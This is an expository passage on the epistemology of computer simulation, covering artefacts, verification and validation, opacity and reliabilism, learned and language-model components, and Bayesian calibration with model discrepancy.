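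Adding space to a model can also stop the outcome from depending on the starting mixture. In some averaged equations, either of two species can win, depending on which is more common at first. In the corresponding spatial model, Durrett and Levin expect the same species to win from any starting mixture. One can find out which by filling half the grid with each species and watching which way the border moves. Durrett describes this as a rule of thumb, supported by proofs in some cases and by simulations in others.

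In 1958 the ecologist Carl Huffaker provided experimental evidence that space matters. He kept plant-eating mites and the mites that prey on them on a network of oranges connected by wooden rods. The two could not persist together when they mixed freely, but they lasted much longer on the network. An equation that assumes perfect mixing is therefore the wrong formalism for the oranges, though the experiment does not show that a grid is the right one.

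### Why the written form matters

Humphreys argued in *Extending Ourselves* that the syntax of equations, meaning their written form, affects what anyone can calculate from them. Long division, for example, is harder with Roman numerals than with Arabic ones. He therefore thought it a mistake, where computation is concerned, to treat a scientific theory as independent of its wording. Philosophers have often done so, regarding two sets of equations with the same solutions as two ways of writing the same theory.

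The syntax of a formula can also affect the results. The rules $x + 3x(1 - x)$ and $4x - 3x^2$ are mathematically identical, and both describe the population with $hr$ = 3. But a computer rounds at different places when it evaluates them, so the answers soon differ in about the sixteenth digit. Because this population is chaotic, the difference roughly doubles at each step, and after about fifty steps the two runs no longer resemble each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that changing the programming language, or the compiler that translates the program for the machine, can also change the results.

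Durán (2023), in *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations*, distinguishes mathematical models, written in mathematical notation, from simulation models, written in a programming language. He argues, more generally, that one cannot always trace a simulation's output back to a mathematical model. He had already applied the distinction to explanation in *Varying the explanatory span* (Durán, 2017). Other philosophers had held that the mathematical model explains the real phenomenon and that the computer merely solves the equations. Durán replied that the results contain artefacts of the simulation model, so scientists have to explain the results before they can explain the phenomenon.

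Durán's example is the simulated moon made of three masses and springs. Its orbit becomes steadily rounder, which Durán attributes to rounding errors. But the model's equations already imply this, since the springs lose energy while the angular momentum stays the same. Rounding may contribute, but Durán gives no measurement to show that it does. His general point is still right, as the populations with long time steps show. The moon example also shows that one can mistake a consequence of the model for an artefact.

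### Telling an artefact from a finding

One could settle the question about the moon by switching off the energy loss in the springs and running the program again. If the orbit still became rounder, the numerical method would be the cause. This test is useful whenever a modeller thinks a particular assumption causes a result.

Galán and colleagues call an assumption "core" if the modeller thinks it matters for the purpose of the model, and "accessory" if it is there only because the program would not run without it. An artefact is an important result that comes from an accessory assumption the modeller wrongly believes to be harmless. For example, a modeller may divide a landscape into square cells without much thought, and the result may disappear with hexagonal ones. An error, by contrast, is a difference between what the modeller thinks the program does and what it actually does. The population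 simulation with $hr = 3$ contains no error if the programmer meant to use Euler's method with that step.

The most direct test for an artefact is therefore to change the accessory assumptions one at a time while keeping the core ones. Modellers can shuffle the order of updating, use a different random-number generator, shorten the steps or refine the grid. The last two are also standard ways to check a program. Galán and colleagues recommend running the model on other machines, rewriting it in another language and recasting it in another formalism, such as equations instead of agents. They note that papers usually describe a model in ordinary mathematics, but the results come from a program that only approximates it. Someone who rebuilds the model from the paper may therefore make different accessory choices, which helps to expose artefacts.

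A rewritten model can also differ from the original by accident. Tolk, Diallo and colleagues (2013), in *Epistemology of Modeling and Simulation*, point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two specifications do the same thing. Modellers have to compare outputs, and a disagreement may be due to an artefact or to a mistake in one of the versions.

It also helps to run the program on a case with a known answer. The logistic equation settles at 1 and the doubling rule has an average of 0.5, so both artefacts are obvious to anyone who knows the mathematics. Without a known answer, versions that share a faulty assumption can agree and all be wrong. Someone who repeated the doubling with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers would get 0 both times. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if the versions differ in the assumption that might be wrong, which limits the value of robustness as evidence.

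If a result depends on an accessory assumption, the modeller should ask whether the assumption is true of the target system. Cooperation that survives only under simultaneous updating would be an artefact in a model of a human town, but it could be a finding in a model of insects that breed once a year. In the insect model, simultaneous updating becomes a core assumption and needs evidence like any other.

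### Components learned from data

In the examples so far, a person wrote the rule that caused the problem. Modellers increasingly let a neural network learn part of a model from data instead. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program changes the weights step by step until the formula fits the data.

Climate modellers have tried using neural networks as parametrisations, for instance to replace the simple formulas for clouds too small for the grid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh (2021) considers such attempts promising, because neural networks can approximate any nonlinear deterministic function and no physical equation represents these clouds adequately. But she doubts that the networks are as reliable as models based on physical and causal principles.

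This doubt is reasonable because the approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists for a given range of conditions, but not that training will find it or that it will work outside that range. The pendulum shows the problem on a small scale. If a one-metre pendulum has a measured period of 2.007 seconds at 5 degrees and 2.021 seconds at 20 degrees, a straight line fits both measurements, and so does a curve that rises with the square of the angle. Between those angles, the two formulas differ by only about two thousandths of a second. At 90 degrees, the line gives 2.09 seconds and the curve 2.31, while the true value is 2.37. Since both formulas fit the measurements, the prediction for wide swings depends on the choice of formalism.

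Weather forecasting provides a larger test, because some neural networks now forecast the whole atmosphere after training on decades of reanalysis. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one such network, FourCastNet, on data with all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or stronger removed. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on the full data, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin had some skill in forecasting them there, so the network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. In the same year Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues found that the European weather centre's main physics-based model made smaller errors than several leading neural networks on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. These results support Kawamleh's doubts for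 networks of that generation. They matter even more for climate projections, which concern conditions no one has yet observed.

Learned components also make artefacts harder to trace. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish not knowing which real patterns a trained network relies on from not understanding how training produced the network. They compare training to a complex natural system, because small changes in the random starting weights or the training data can produce a very different network. The starting weights are clearly an accessory assumption, and researchers can test their influence by training several networks from different starting weights. Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be impossible to remove, because the features that cause it also make learning work.

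A network can inherit artefacts too, if its training examples come from another simulation. In the Science Museum's *The problem with digital computers*, Coveney, who co-wrote the study of binary numbers, warns that training on data from chaotic simulations may sometimes produce "artificial stupidity".

### Language models as agents

Social scientists have begun to use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, as the agents in simulations. Instead of writing a rule such as Schelling's, the modeller describes a person and a situation in words and asks the language model what that person would do. One well-known early simulation had 25 agents in a virtual village, and later ones have had more than 10,000.

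*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of this kind. The "fluency fallacy" is the mistake of trusting an agent because it talks convincingly. In one version of the Turing test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human participant 73 per cent of the time. But an agent can sound like a person without making decisions as people do, and a simulation of a new policy depends on its agents' decisions.

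The "gap" lies between individual answers and the behaviour of the whole simulated society. A slight tendency to give agreeable answers might hardly matter in one conversation, but if thousands of agents share it, the simulation may show a consensus that the real population would not reach. Taillandier and colleagues worry that agents with very different descriptions may drift towards an "average persona". Starting with varied descriptions does not rule this out, and they say that researchers need to measure whether it happens.

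Language models add many more accessory assumptions than Schelling's board did. The modeller has to choose a model, its version and the exact wording of the instructions, and two instructions with the same meaning can lead to different behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues set minimum conditions for using simulations with language models to explore hypotheses. The overall pattern should persist when the random seed changes, when the instructions are paraphrased and when another language model is used, and it must be testable against data that could prove it wrong. The first three conditions test for artefacts, but they are not enough by themselves, because most language models learn from similar text and may share the same biases.

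How strictly a simulation must be validated depends on its use. Taillandier and colleagues see value in language-model agents for serious games and training exercises, where people need a plausible story. They think current methods do not support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results. To explain a social process, they recommend putting the language model inside a conventional agent-based simulation, which uses explicit rules for things like space, money and traffic. However, they warn that this can lead to "physics washing", where a carefully built environment makes the agents' untested behaviour look more trustworthy than it is.

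They also ask for evidence that the language model explains more than a simple rule would. In a study of segregation, a modeller could run the same board twice, once with language-model agents and once with Schelling's rule. If both runs produced the same pattern of segregation, the language model would have added nothing to the explanation. If the patterns differed, the modeller would need data on how real people choose where to live to decide which was closer to the truth.

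## Checking the program and the model

A result that holds when the accessory assumptions are changed may still come from a mistake in the program or from a model that does not fit the target system. Scientists and engineers check for these faults separately. Verification means checking that the program solves the model's equations accurately enough, and validation means checking that the model represents the target system well enough for its intended use.

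### Three checks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended algorithm. Solution verification checks that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. A program can pass one check and fail the other.

| Check | How the coffee program could fail | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
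| Code verification | A typing error divides the temperature gap by 22 instead of 20 to get the loss per minute | Run the program on a problem with a known answer |
| Solution verification | Two-minute steps make the coffee 0.8 degrees too cool after six minutes | Shorten the steps and see whether the output settles |
| Validation | The equation leaves out evaporation | Compare the output with measurements |

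Known answers are scarce, because researchers mostly simulate equations that nobody can solve exactly. The exact solutions they do have often come from simplified problems that leave much of the code unused. Jebeile and Ardourel (2019), in *Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism*, describe a way round this called the method of manufactured solutions. The tester makes up a solution and then alters the equation so that the made-up solution satisfies it. For example, one could decide that the coffee should cool by exactly 3 degrees a minute, so that $T = 90 - 3t$. Newton's law does not allow this, but it does with an artificial heating term added:

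$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.05\,(T - 20) + 0.5 - 0.15t.$$

Euler's method is exact when the solution is a straight line, so a correct program gives 84.00 °C after the first two-minute step. The program with the typing error gives 84.64 °C. The test checks only the code, so it doesn't matter that real coffee doesn't cool at a constant rate.

### Refining the steps

To verify a solution, modellers usually run the program several times with shorter and shorter steps. Suppose the output is 0.84 with a step of 4, 0.96 with a step of 2 and 0.99 with a step of 1. With many methods, once the steps are short enough, the output at step $h$ is roughly

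$$f(h) = f_0 + C h^p,$$

where $f_0$ is the value that the output approaches as the steps shrink to nothing, $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of convergence. The first halving changed the output by 0.12 and the next by 0.03. According to the formula, the ratio of these changes is $2^p$. Since it is 4, $p$ is 2 and the method is converging at second order, which means that halving the step divides the error by four. Further halvings would add a quarter of 0.03, then a quarter of that, and so on, which comes to 0.01 in total. The limit is therefore 1.00.

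Three outputs are just enough to solve for the three unknowns, so they cannot also test the formula. A fourth run with a step of 0.5 could test it, since the output should be 0.9975 if the formula holds.

The order of convergence is also a check on the code. Euler's method is first-order, so halving the step should roughly halve the error. With steps of 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes, the coffee program gives 71.03, 71.46 and 71.66 °C after six minutes. The change between successive results roughly halves, from 0.43 to 0.20 °C, as expected. If the programmer had meant to use a second-order method, the same results would suggest a mistake.

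None of this is evidence about the world. The limit of 1.00 follows from the program's equations, without any measurement, and the program would still converge on it if the real quantity were measured as 1.40. Convergence does not even show that the program contains the intended equation. With the typing error, the coffee program converges just as well, but on 73.29 °C instead of 71.86 °C. Modellers therefore need to check the program against a known answer as well as run a refinement test.

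Validation needs observations. The engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, whom Durán and Formanek quote, divide it into three tasks: measuring how far the output is from experimental results, extrapolating to the conditions in which people will use the model, and deciding whether the model is accurate enough there. Extrapolation is often the hard part, because people tend to simulate what they cannot observe. Where data on the whole system are sparse, modellers can test parts of the model separately, for instance by comparing a formula for cloud droplets with a laboratory experiment.

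Wendy Parker complains that much model evaluation is "little more than side-by-side comparison" of output and data. She proposes asking how likely the simulation would have been to give the same result if the hypothesis were false. By this standard, a match obtained by adjusting $k$ is poor evidence for Newton's law, because many other cooling laws would have matched too.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

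The word "validated" can suggest more than a limited comparison with data. In 1986 the United States Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) replies that nobody can determine this for a model of a natural system, or verify such a model in the sense of showing that it is true.

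They argue that people can prove a statement only within a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside can interfere. Suppose a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains, but goes out in the rain because a parent has died. The promise was sincere, but it did not cover every circumstance. Models of nature are incomplete in a similar way. To model groundwater, people need to know how easily water flows through each block of rock, which may be metres or kilometres across. Geologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale and in only some places. Drilling everywhere would change the flow.

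Concluding that a model is true because its predictions match observations is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A writer who stays home to revise whenever it rains may also do so on a sunny day, so finding the writer at home does not prove that it is raining. Several different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out without anyone noticing. Modellers also tend to keep adjusting a model until it fits. Some hydrologists adjusted their models to half of their data and "verified" them on the other half, but the models almost always needed further adjustment at that stage, so Oreskes and colleagues count this supposed verification as more calibration.

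Oreskes and colleagues also cite evidence that a good fit to the past can mislead. In a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers had later checked, none had accurately predicted the future. Modellers had fitted some of them to records too short to cover the natural range of conditions. They therefore prefer to say that observations "confirm" a model, which is a matter of degree, and to describe its fit as good, fair or poor.

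Modellers have long disagreed about whether models can be validated. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential, others called it impossible, and others held that one can only show a model to be invalid. They disagree partly about what the word means. Engineers commonly define validation as determining *how* accurately a model represents the real world, given its intended uses. That requires only a comparison and a standard, not a closed system. If the argument about closed systems ruled out validation in this sense, it would also rule out testing any other scientific claim, since Oreskes and colleagues accept that no scientific hypothesis can be proved.

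The narrower definition is a good answer to the logical argument, but it does not settle who chooses the standard. A waste model can count as valid because it is adequate for showing compliance with a regulation, even if the regulation is too lax. Observations also cover only a few decades, whereas the waste will be dangerous for many thousands of years. Validation is therefore a judgement about adequacy for purpose, and a claim to have validated a model means little unless it states which quantity was checked, under what conditions and how accurately.

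### New problems or old ones

Frigg and Reiss use the division into two checks to argue that simulation raises no new philosophical problems about knowledge. They say there are only two questions to ask about a simulation's result. The first is whether the computed solution is close enough to the true one, which is a purely mathematical question once people have agreed what "close enough" means. The second is whether the equations represent the target system, which people can equally ask about equations they solve on paper.

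For example, a pendulum might have a hinge halfway down its arm. When the hinge is locked, it is an ordinary pendulum with a solvable equation. When the hinge is free, the modeller has to calculate the motion numerically. But the symbols in the equations still stand for the same angles and positions, and the modeller has the same reasons as before to think the equations describe the pendulum. Finding an exact solution would not change how the model relates to the world.

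Eric Winsberg thinks this division leaves out most of what researchers do to justify a simulation. He describes knowledge from simulation as downward, motley and autonomous. Durán's *Eric Winsberg y la epistemología de las simulaciones computacionales* explains the terms with Winsberg's example of a red giant, a large and unstable star.

- *Downward* means that researchers start from an accepted theory, here the physics of fluids, and work towards a particular case.
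- *Motley* means that they also rely on many things besides theory. Friction in the star's gas affects the flow, but it acts on scales too small for the grid, so modellers leave it out of the equations and add a made-up factor to compensate.
- *Autonomous* means that they cannot justify the results just by comparing them with observations, because nobody can observe the gas flowing inside the star.

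Frigg and Reiss reply that none of these features is new. Physicists were already using simplifications and made-up factors when they modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, with pencil and paper. They add that the features do not make a result trustworthy. Certain economic models of booms and recessions start from theory, go beyond the data and contain many approximations, yet economists do not generally regard their results as reliable. Winsberg answers that they misunderstood his point, which was that a theory of knowledge has to explain how simulations with these features can be reliable. He also argues that the combination of all three features is new.

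The claim about the combination is hard to assess, because a combination of old features may or may not create a new problem. The description also suits physics better than fields without an established theory, as Parker points out. Schelling, for example, did not derive his segregation board from an accepted theory of how people choose homes. Winsberg's more important objection is that modellers cannot answer the two questions separately in practice, and one of the main examples is a method for simulating the weather.

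### Arakawa's scheme

In 1956 Norman Phillips produced the first computer model of the whole atmosphere's circulation whose output resembled real weather maps. The American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* reports that the model's winds began to look strange after about twenty simulated days, and that by thirty days the numbers were unlike anything on Earth. Phillips first suspected rounding errors, but the usual remedies did not help.

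The cause was the grid. The program stores the wind only at certain points, where some short waves are indistinguishable from long ones. For example, a wave one and a third grid spacings long has the same values at the grid points as a wave four spacings long. This is called aliasing. Short waves keep appearing because the equations multiply quantities together, and the product of two waves contains a shorter one. The program represents this shorter wave as a long one, which puts its energy in the wrong place. After many steps, the false energy grows without limit.

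Akio Arakawa had moved from Japan to Los Angeles to write a program for the meteorologist Yale Mintz. He persuaded Mintz to wait while he worked on this problem. He wanted a way of calculating on the grid that would keep two totals constant, so that no part of the flow could grow without limit. These were the energy of the wind and its enstrophy, which depends on the square of the vorticity, the rate at which the air spins at each point.

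In the ordinary scheme, one grid point could gain more squared vorticity from its interaction with a neighbour than the neighbour lost. Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, required the gain and the loss to be equal for every pair, and did the same for energy. The term for how the wind carries vorticity can be written in several ways that are equivalent in calculus but slightly different on a grid. Arakawa found that averaging three of them equally keeps both totals constant.

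Keeping both totals constant also limits how much energy can move into short waves. A wave's enstrophy is proportional to its energy times the square of its wave number, the number of waves that fit into a given distance. Suppose a wave with wave number 2 loses one unit of energy to waves with wave numbers 1 and 4. If the longer wave gains $x$ units and the shorter one $y$, then

$$x + y = 1, \qquad 1^2x + 4^2y = 2^2.$$

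The solution is $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.2$, so only a fifth of the energy goes to the shorter wave.

Some colleagues objected that the real atmosphere does not conserve enstrophy, so Arakawa was forcing the model to do something false. He replied that the constraint was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically. It worked very well, and many other groups adopted it. James Hansen's group at NASA used it in a climate model with grid cells up to a thousand kilometres wide, and even that coarse model produced a jet stream.

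Winsberg concludes that modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel the errors of the grid. In such cases, they have no separate set of "right" equations to validate first and then solve accurately, because they adjust the equations and the method together until the combination works.

Arakawa's paper makes the example less clear-cut. It deals with a simplified, two-dimensional flow without friction, whose exact equations conserve both energy and enstrophy. A program that creates enstrophy is therefore solving those equations wrongly, and modellers can show this without weather data. To that extent, the scheme is an improvement in verification. The ordinary scheme and the new one have the same order of accuracy, so a modeller who compared only the order would have missed the difference. Winsberg's reading fits better when modellers use the scheme for the real atmosphere, which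 has friction, heating and vertical motion. There the scheme imposes a false constraint, and its main justification is that the simulated weather looks right.

### Whether the checks come apart

Winsberg also argues more generally that mathematicians can seldom show that a computed solution to complicated nonlinear equations is close to the true one. Modellers therefore test the model and the solution method together by comparing the output with known facts about the target system, and they trust the combination if the output matches.

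Frigg and Reiss accept this as a description of practice, but they think the two questions are still worth asking separately. If the package fails, the remedy depends on whether the equations or the calculation is at fault. If it succeeds, two errors may be cancelling out, and they may not cancel under new conditions. Frigg and Reiss concede that simulation does add a difficulty. When a model with an exact solution fails, the fault must lie in its assumptions, unless someone made a mistake, whereas a simulation may fail because of its assumptions or its algorithm. This is a version of the Duhem problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. Simulation extends this old problem to the solving of a model's equations.

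Margaret Morrison thinks Winsberg underestimates the mathematics. Jebeile and Ardourel support her by pointing to properties of a method that one can establish before seeing any data. A method is consistent if the error it introduces in one step vanishes as the steps shrink, and convergent if the error over the whole run does. They also describe a growing use of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking software, in aerospace, defence and other fields where failure could be disastrous. They conclude that how far checking the program can be separated from checking the model depends on the field. The separation may be clean for an aircraft's software but not for a climate model.

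Johannes Lenhard objects that modellers have to set a model's parameters before they can run it, and they often do so by comparing its output with data. In those cases, validation begins before verification. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that once the parameters have their values, modellers can go back and do each check separately. This is a good answer, provided mathematical arguments are available for the verification.

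Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, rejects both the claim that researchers *can* always check the program separately from the model and the claim that they *must*. He surveyed programs that simulate galaxy formation and found that their developers had not accumulated verification tests as the textbooks would suggest. They had designed some tests to explore how different numerical methods behave, for example when two fluids mix, and not just to confirm that one program was accurate. Kadowaki argues that researchers in such fields may let physical and numerical reasons support each other. That seems right where nothing better is available, but it does not remove the danger that errors will cancel each other out. This danger is greatest when researchers apply a program to conditions for which they have no data.

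### Opacity

The two checks may be separate in principle, but nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. A person who checked one operation per second would need about 32 million years to check a run of a million billion operations. Paul Humphreys calls this epistemic opacity. He defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are.

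Ordinary opacity is common and often easy to remove. The coffee program is opaque to someone who has not read it, but they could read it in a minute. Essential opacity cannot be removed this way, though what counts as essential depends on what "could never" means. Someone could check a million billion operations without logical contradiction, so Durán and Formanek take Humphreys to mean that people cannot do it with their limited time and minds.

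Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad programming, because well-designed software consists of modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good design also creates opacity, because it involves deliberately hiding the details of each module from programmers working on the others. Modules help people find mistakes but do not allow anyone to survey the whole calculation.

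### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too. Similarly, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are right most of the time.

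In Goldman's version, the person does not need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists should be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation;
- robustness, meaning that a result persists when modellers change the model;
- a record of successes and failures with similar simulations;
- expert knowledge, which they consider a weak source by itself.

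Each source has to be reliable too. For instance, a run of Schelling's model is not trustworthy if a faulty random-number generator placed the agents at the start. This leads to a chain of further checks, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot tell where it ends. Most accounts of justification face a similar regress, but it means that a modeller cannot use the theory to work out how much checking is enough. The idea that a working computer simply passes on the warrant of the model's assumptions, which Symons and Alvarado criticised, has the same limitation.

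John Symons and Jack Horner argue that the usual statistical methods cannot describe how errors are distributed in a program. Scientists usually measure how reliable a process is by taking a sample of cases and estimating the error rate. But programs contain many instructions of the form "if this, do that", and each one splits the possible runs into different paths. A mistake on one path may never affect the others. Symons and Horner conclude that the only sure way to find such errors is to test every path. That is impossible for typical scientific software, which has more than 100 million paths. A program with only 27 independent yes-or-no branches already has about 134 million. If each test took an hour, 100 million tests would take a computer more than 11,000 years.

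One reply is that a user needs to know only how often the program goes wrong in actual use, not what happens on every path. If 3,000 runs chosen at random from the conditions of use all give the right answer, the user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand will fail. This argument is sound for a program that calculates tax. It helps less with a simulation of next century's climate, because nobody has 3,000 right answers to compare with, and a new climate may make the program follow paths that the tests never reached. Symons and Horner do not conclude that people should distrust all software, and Durán and Formanek cite them as allies who think that trust is possible without complete testing.

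According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramón Alvarado further objected in 2025 that people cannot judge a technical device's reliability only from the outside, because they also need to know what kinds of errors it makes and where those errors come from. He thinks opacity matters most when people need to know how something fails.

A defender of reliabilism can point out that people trusted microscopes before they had a full theory of how they work, because they could check them by viewing the same specimen with different instruments or by viewing objects whose structure they already knew. This is a good reply where such comparisons are possible. Where they are not, Alvarado's point is strong, because past success does not show where a method will fail. For example, FourCastNet's good record on ordinary weather did not show that the version trained without strong cyclones would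 fail on them.

### Black holes and brand-new code

Astronomers face these questions when they make images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into something like a single dish the size of the Earth. Because there are so few dishes, many different images fit the data. To choose among them, astronomers need algorithms with extra assumptions, for example about how smooth the image is. The analysis is slow, and the collaboration took until 2024 to publish its images of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from 2018 data. Machine learning could speed up the analysis but would make it more opaque.

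Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can use such opaque methods without first understanding their inner workings, provided that other methods independently check the results. This supports computational reliabilism even for objects that nobody can visit. However, they find a more troubling kind of opacity in the simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Besides the difficulty posed by the number of steps, researchers do not fully understand why the models succeed in some respects and fail in others. A learning algorithm trained on these simulations could inherit their faults, so Doboszewski and Elder see the simulations, rather than the algorithm's own opacity, as the main obstacle to using machine learning for this source.

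That is close to Alvarado's worry, and it suggests a compromise. Researchers can tolerate not knowing every step if they have independent checks, but it is more serious if they don't know why a model fails, because they cannot tell which of its other results to distrust.

A newly written program has no record of past use by which to judge it. This problem has become more common because AI systems now write whole simulations from descriptions in ordinary language. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) compares such programs with the standard libraries that physicists have used for decades. Few users read a library's code either, but millions of people have run it and would probably have noticed a systematic error. A newly generated simulation has "a population of one", and a wrong trajectory looks as plausible on a graph as a correct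 one.

A reliabilist might answer that the relevant process is the AI system, which has a track record, rather than the single program it wrote. If the system has written thousands of correct simulations, the next one is probably correct too. This record is some evidence, but Engelhardt points out that the boundary between what these systems do well and badly is irregular and hard to see, so success on one task may be weak evidence of success on a similar one. He therefore wants users to run a full set of checks on every generated program: trying a case with a known answer, halving the time step, confirming that energy stays constant where it should, and switching off effects such as air resistance to see whether the program reproduces a simpler result.

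Asking the same AI system to write the program again is a much weaker check, because both versions may contain the same mistake. The AI system often runs the checks as well, and Engelhardt insists that it should never be the only judge of whether its program has passed. A user can check the coffee program independently by working out the exact temperature after six minutes on a pocket calculator and comparing it with the output.

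## Estimating parameters when the model is known to be wrong

A simulation can pass all these checks and still depend on parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as $k$ in the coffee model. Modellers usually estimate them by calibration, working backwards from observations. Statisticians call this an inverse problem, and calculating output from parameters a forward problem. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Calculating the stress at one point from the stiffness of the tissue is a forward problem, and estimating the stiffness from stretching tests is an inverse problem.

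The example of the two kinds of mug was also an inverse problem. It assumed that, with the right value of $k$, the program would match the measured coffee temperatures exactly, apart from thermometer error. Hardly any real model is that accurate, and the usual methods can go badly wrong when the model isn't.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

The simplest approach to calibration assumes that each observation equals the simulator's output plus random noise. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, calls this very common but says that it has a major flaw, because the observations come from the real system and the simulator never matches that system exactly. In 2001 he and Marc Kennedy had proposed adding a term for the difference:

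$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is an observation made under conditions $x_i$, $\eta(x_i, \theta)$ is the simulator's output under those conditions with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. The new term, $\delta(x_i)$, is the model discrepancy, an unknown curve that the modeller has to estimate along with the parameters.

How much the new term matters depends partly on the kind of parameter. A tuning parameter, such as a number in a cloud formula, is there only to make the output fit, so its value doesn't need to mean anything outside the model. A physical parameter, such as the strength of gravity, has a true value in the world, and people often calibrate a model to find it.

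### The simple machine

O'Hagan's main example is a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The model says that the work is $bx$, where $b$ is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if nothing were lost. The true value of $b$ is 0.65. But the real machine loses some work to friction, and it actually produces

$$\frac{0.65x}{1 + 0.05x}.$$

For very small efforts the denominator is almost 1, so the losses vanish and the real curve has a slope of 0.65. The parameter therefore has a true value, 0.65, even though the model is false.

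Suppose an engineer ignores the discrepancy and fits the model to noisy observations spread evenly between $x$ = 0.1 and $x$ = 4. O'Hagan gives these results:

| Observations | Estimate of $b$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the engineer still is about $b$. More data make the engineer more certain of a wrong value, since the true value is about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91.

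The reason is visible in the formula for the estimate. Fitting a line through the origin by least squares gives

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum x_i z_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{\sum x_i^2\,(z_i/x_i)}{\sum x_i^2},$$

which is an average of the ratios of work to effort, weighted by the square of the effort. The ratio is 0.619 at $x$ = 1 and 0.542 at $x$ = 4, and the large efforts, where friction matters most, count most. The answer also depends on where the data lie. With unlimited observations between 0.1 and 2 the estimate would be 0.605, and between 2 and 6 it would be 0.529.

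Knowing the true value of $b$ would not always improve predictions. At $x$ = 6 the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.9 with the true value of 0.65 and a closer 3.39 with the wrong value of 0.565, because the wrong value partly makes up for the missing friction. At $x$ = 0.5 the real output is 0.317, and the true value does better, predicting 0.325 against 0.283. An engineer who wants to know the machine's ideal efficiency should therefore use a different value of $b$ from one who wants to predict its output under load.

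O'Hagan's other example shows how misleading a precise estimate can be. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the model has one parameter for the initial heating and one for the cooling. O'Hagan fitted the model to 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1 and estimated that the temperature peaks at time 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47, but the real peak is at 2.24. Observations between 0.4 and 4 gave a much better estimate of the peak, 2.52, but the worst estimate of the initial heating rate, 12.77 instead of 10.

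### What a discrepancy term repairs

Kennedy and O'Hagan represented the unknown discrepancy with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves and treats similar values at neighbouring points as likely. In the basic version, before any data come in, the curve is as likely to lie above zero as below it.

Adding this term makes the engineer's uncertainty about $b$ much wider, and it no longer shrinks around a wrong value as data accumulate. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) similarly reports that, in a model of blood flow, a discrepancy term gave more reasonable uncertainty for two physical parameters whose estimates were biased and overconfident without it. The term also improves predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan's predictions for the machine at $x$ = 1.5 got better as the number of observations grew,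 because the discrepancy curve fitted the error left by the straight line.

But the data still cannot determine $b$. At $x$ = 4 the machine produces 2.167 units of work. If $b$ is 0.65, the line gives 2.6 and the discrepancy must be −0.433. If $b$ is 0.5, the line gives 2.0 and the discrepancy must be +0.167. We can calculate a discrepancy in the same way at every other effort, so any value of $b$ can be paired with a discrepancy curve that makes the total exactly right. Statisticians say that $b$ is not identifiable, because even unlimited data would reveal only the sum of the line and the discrepancy, not how to divide it between them.

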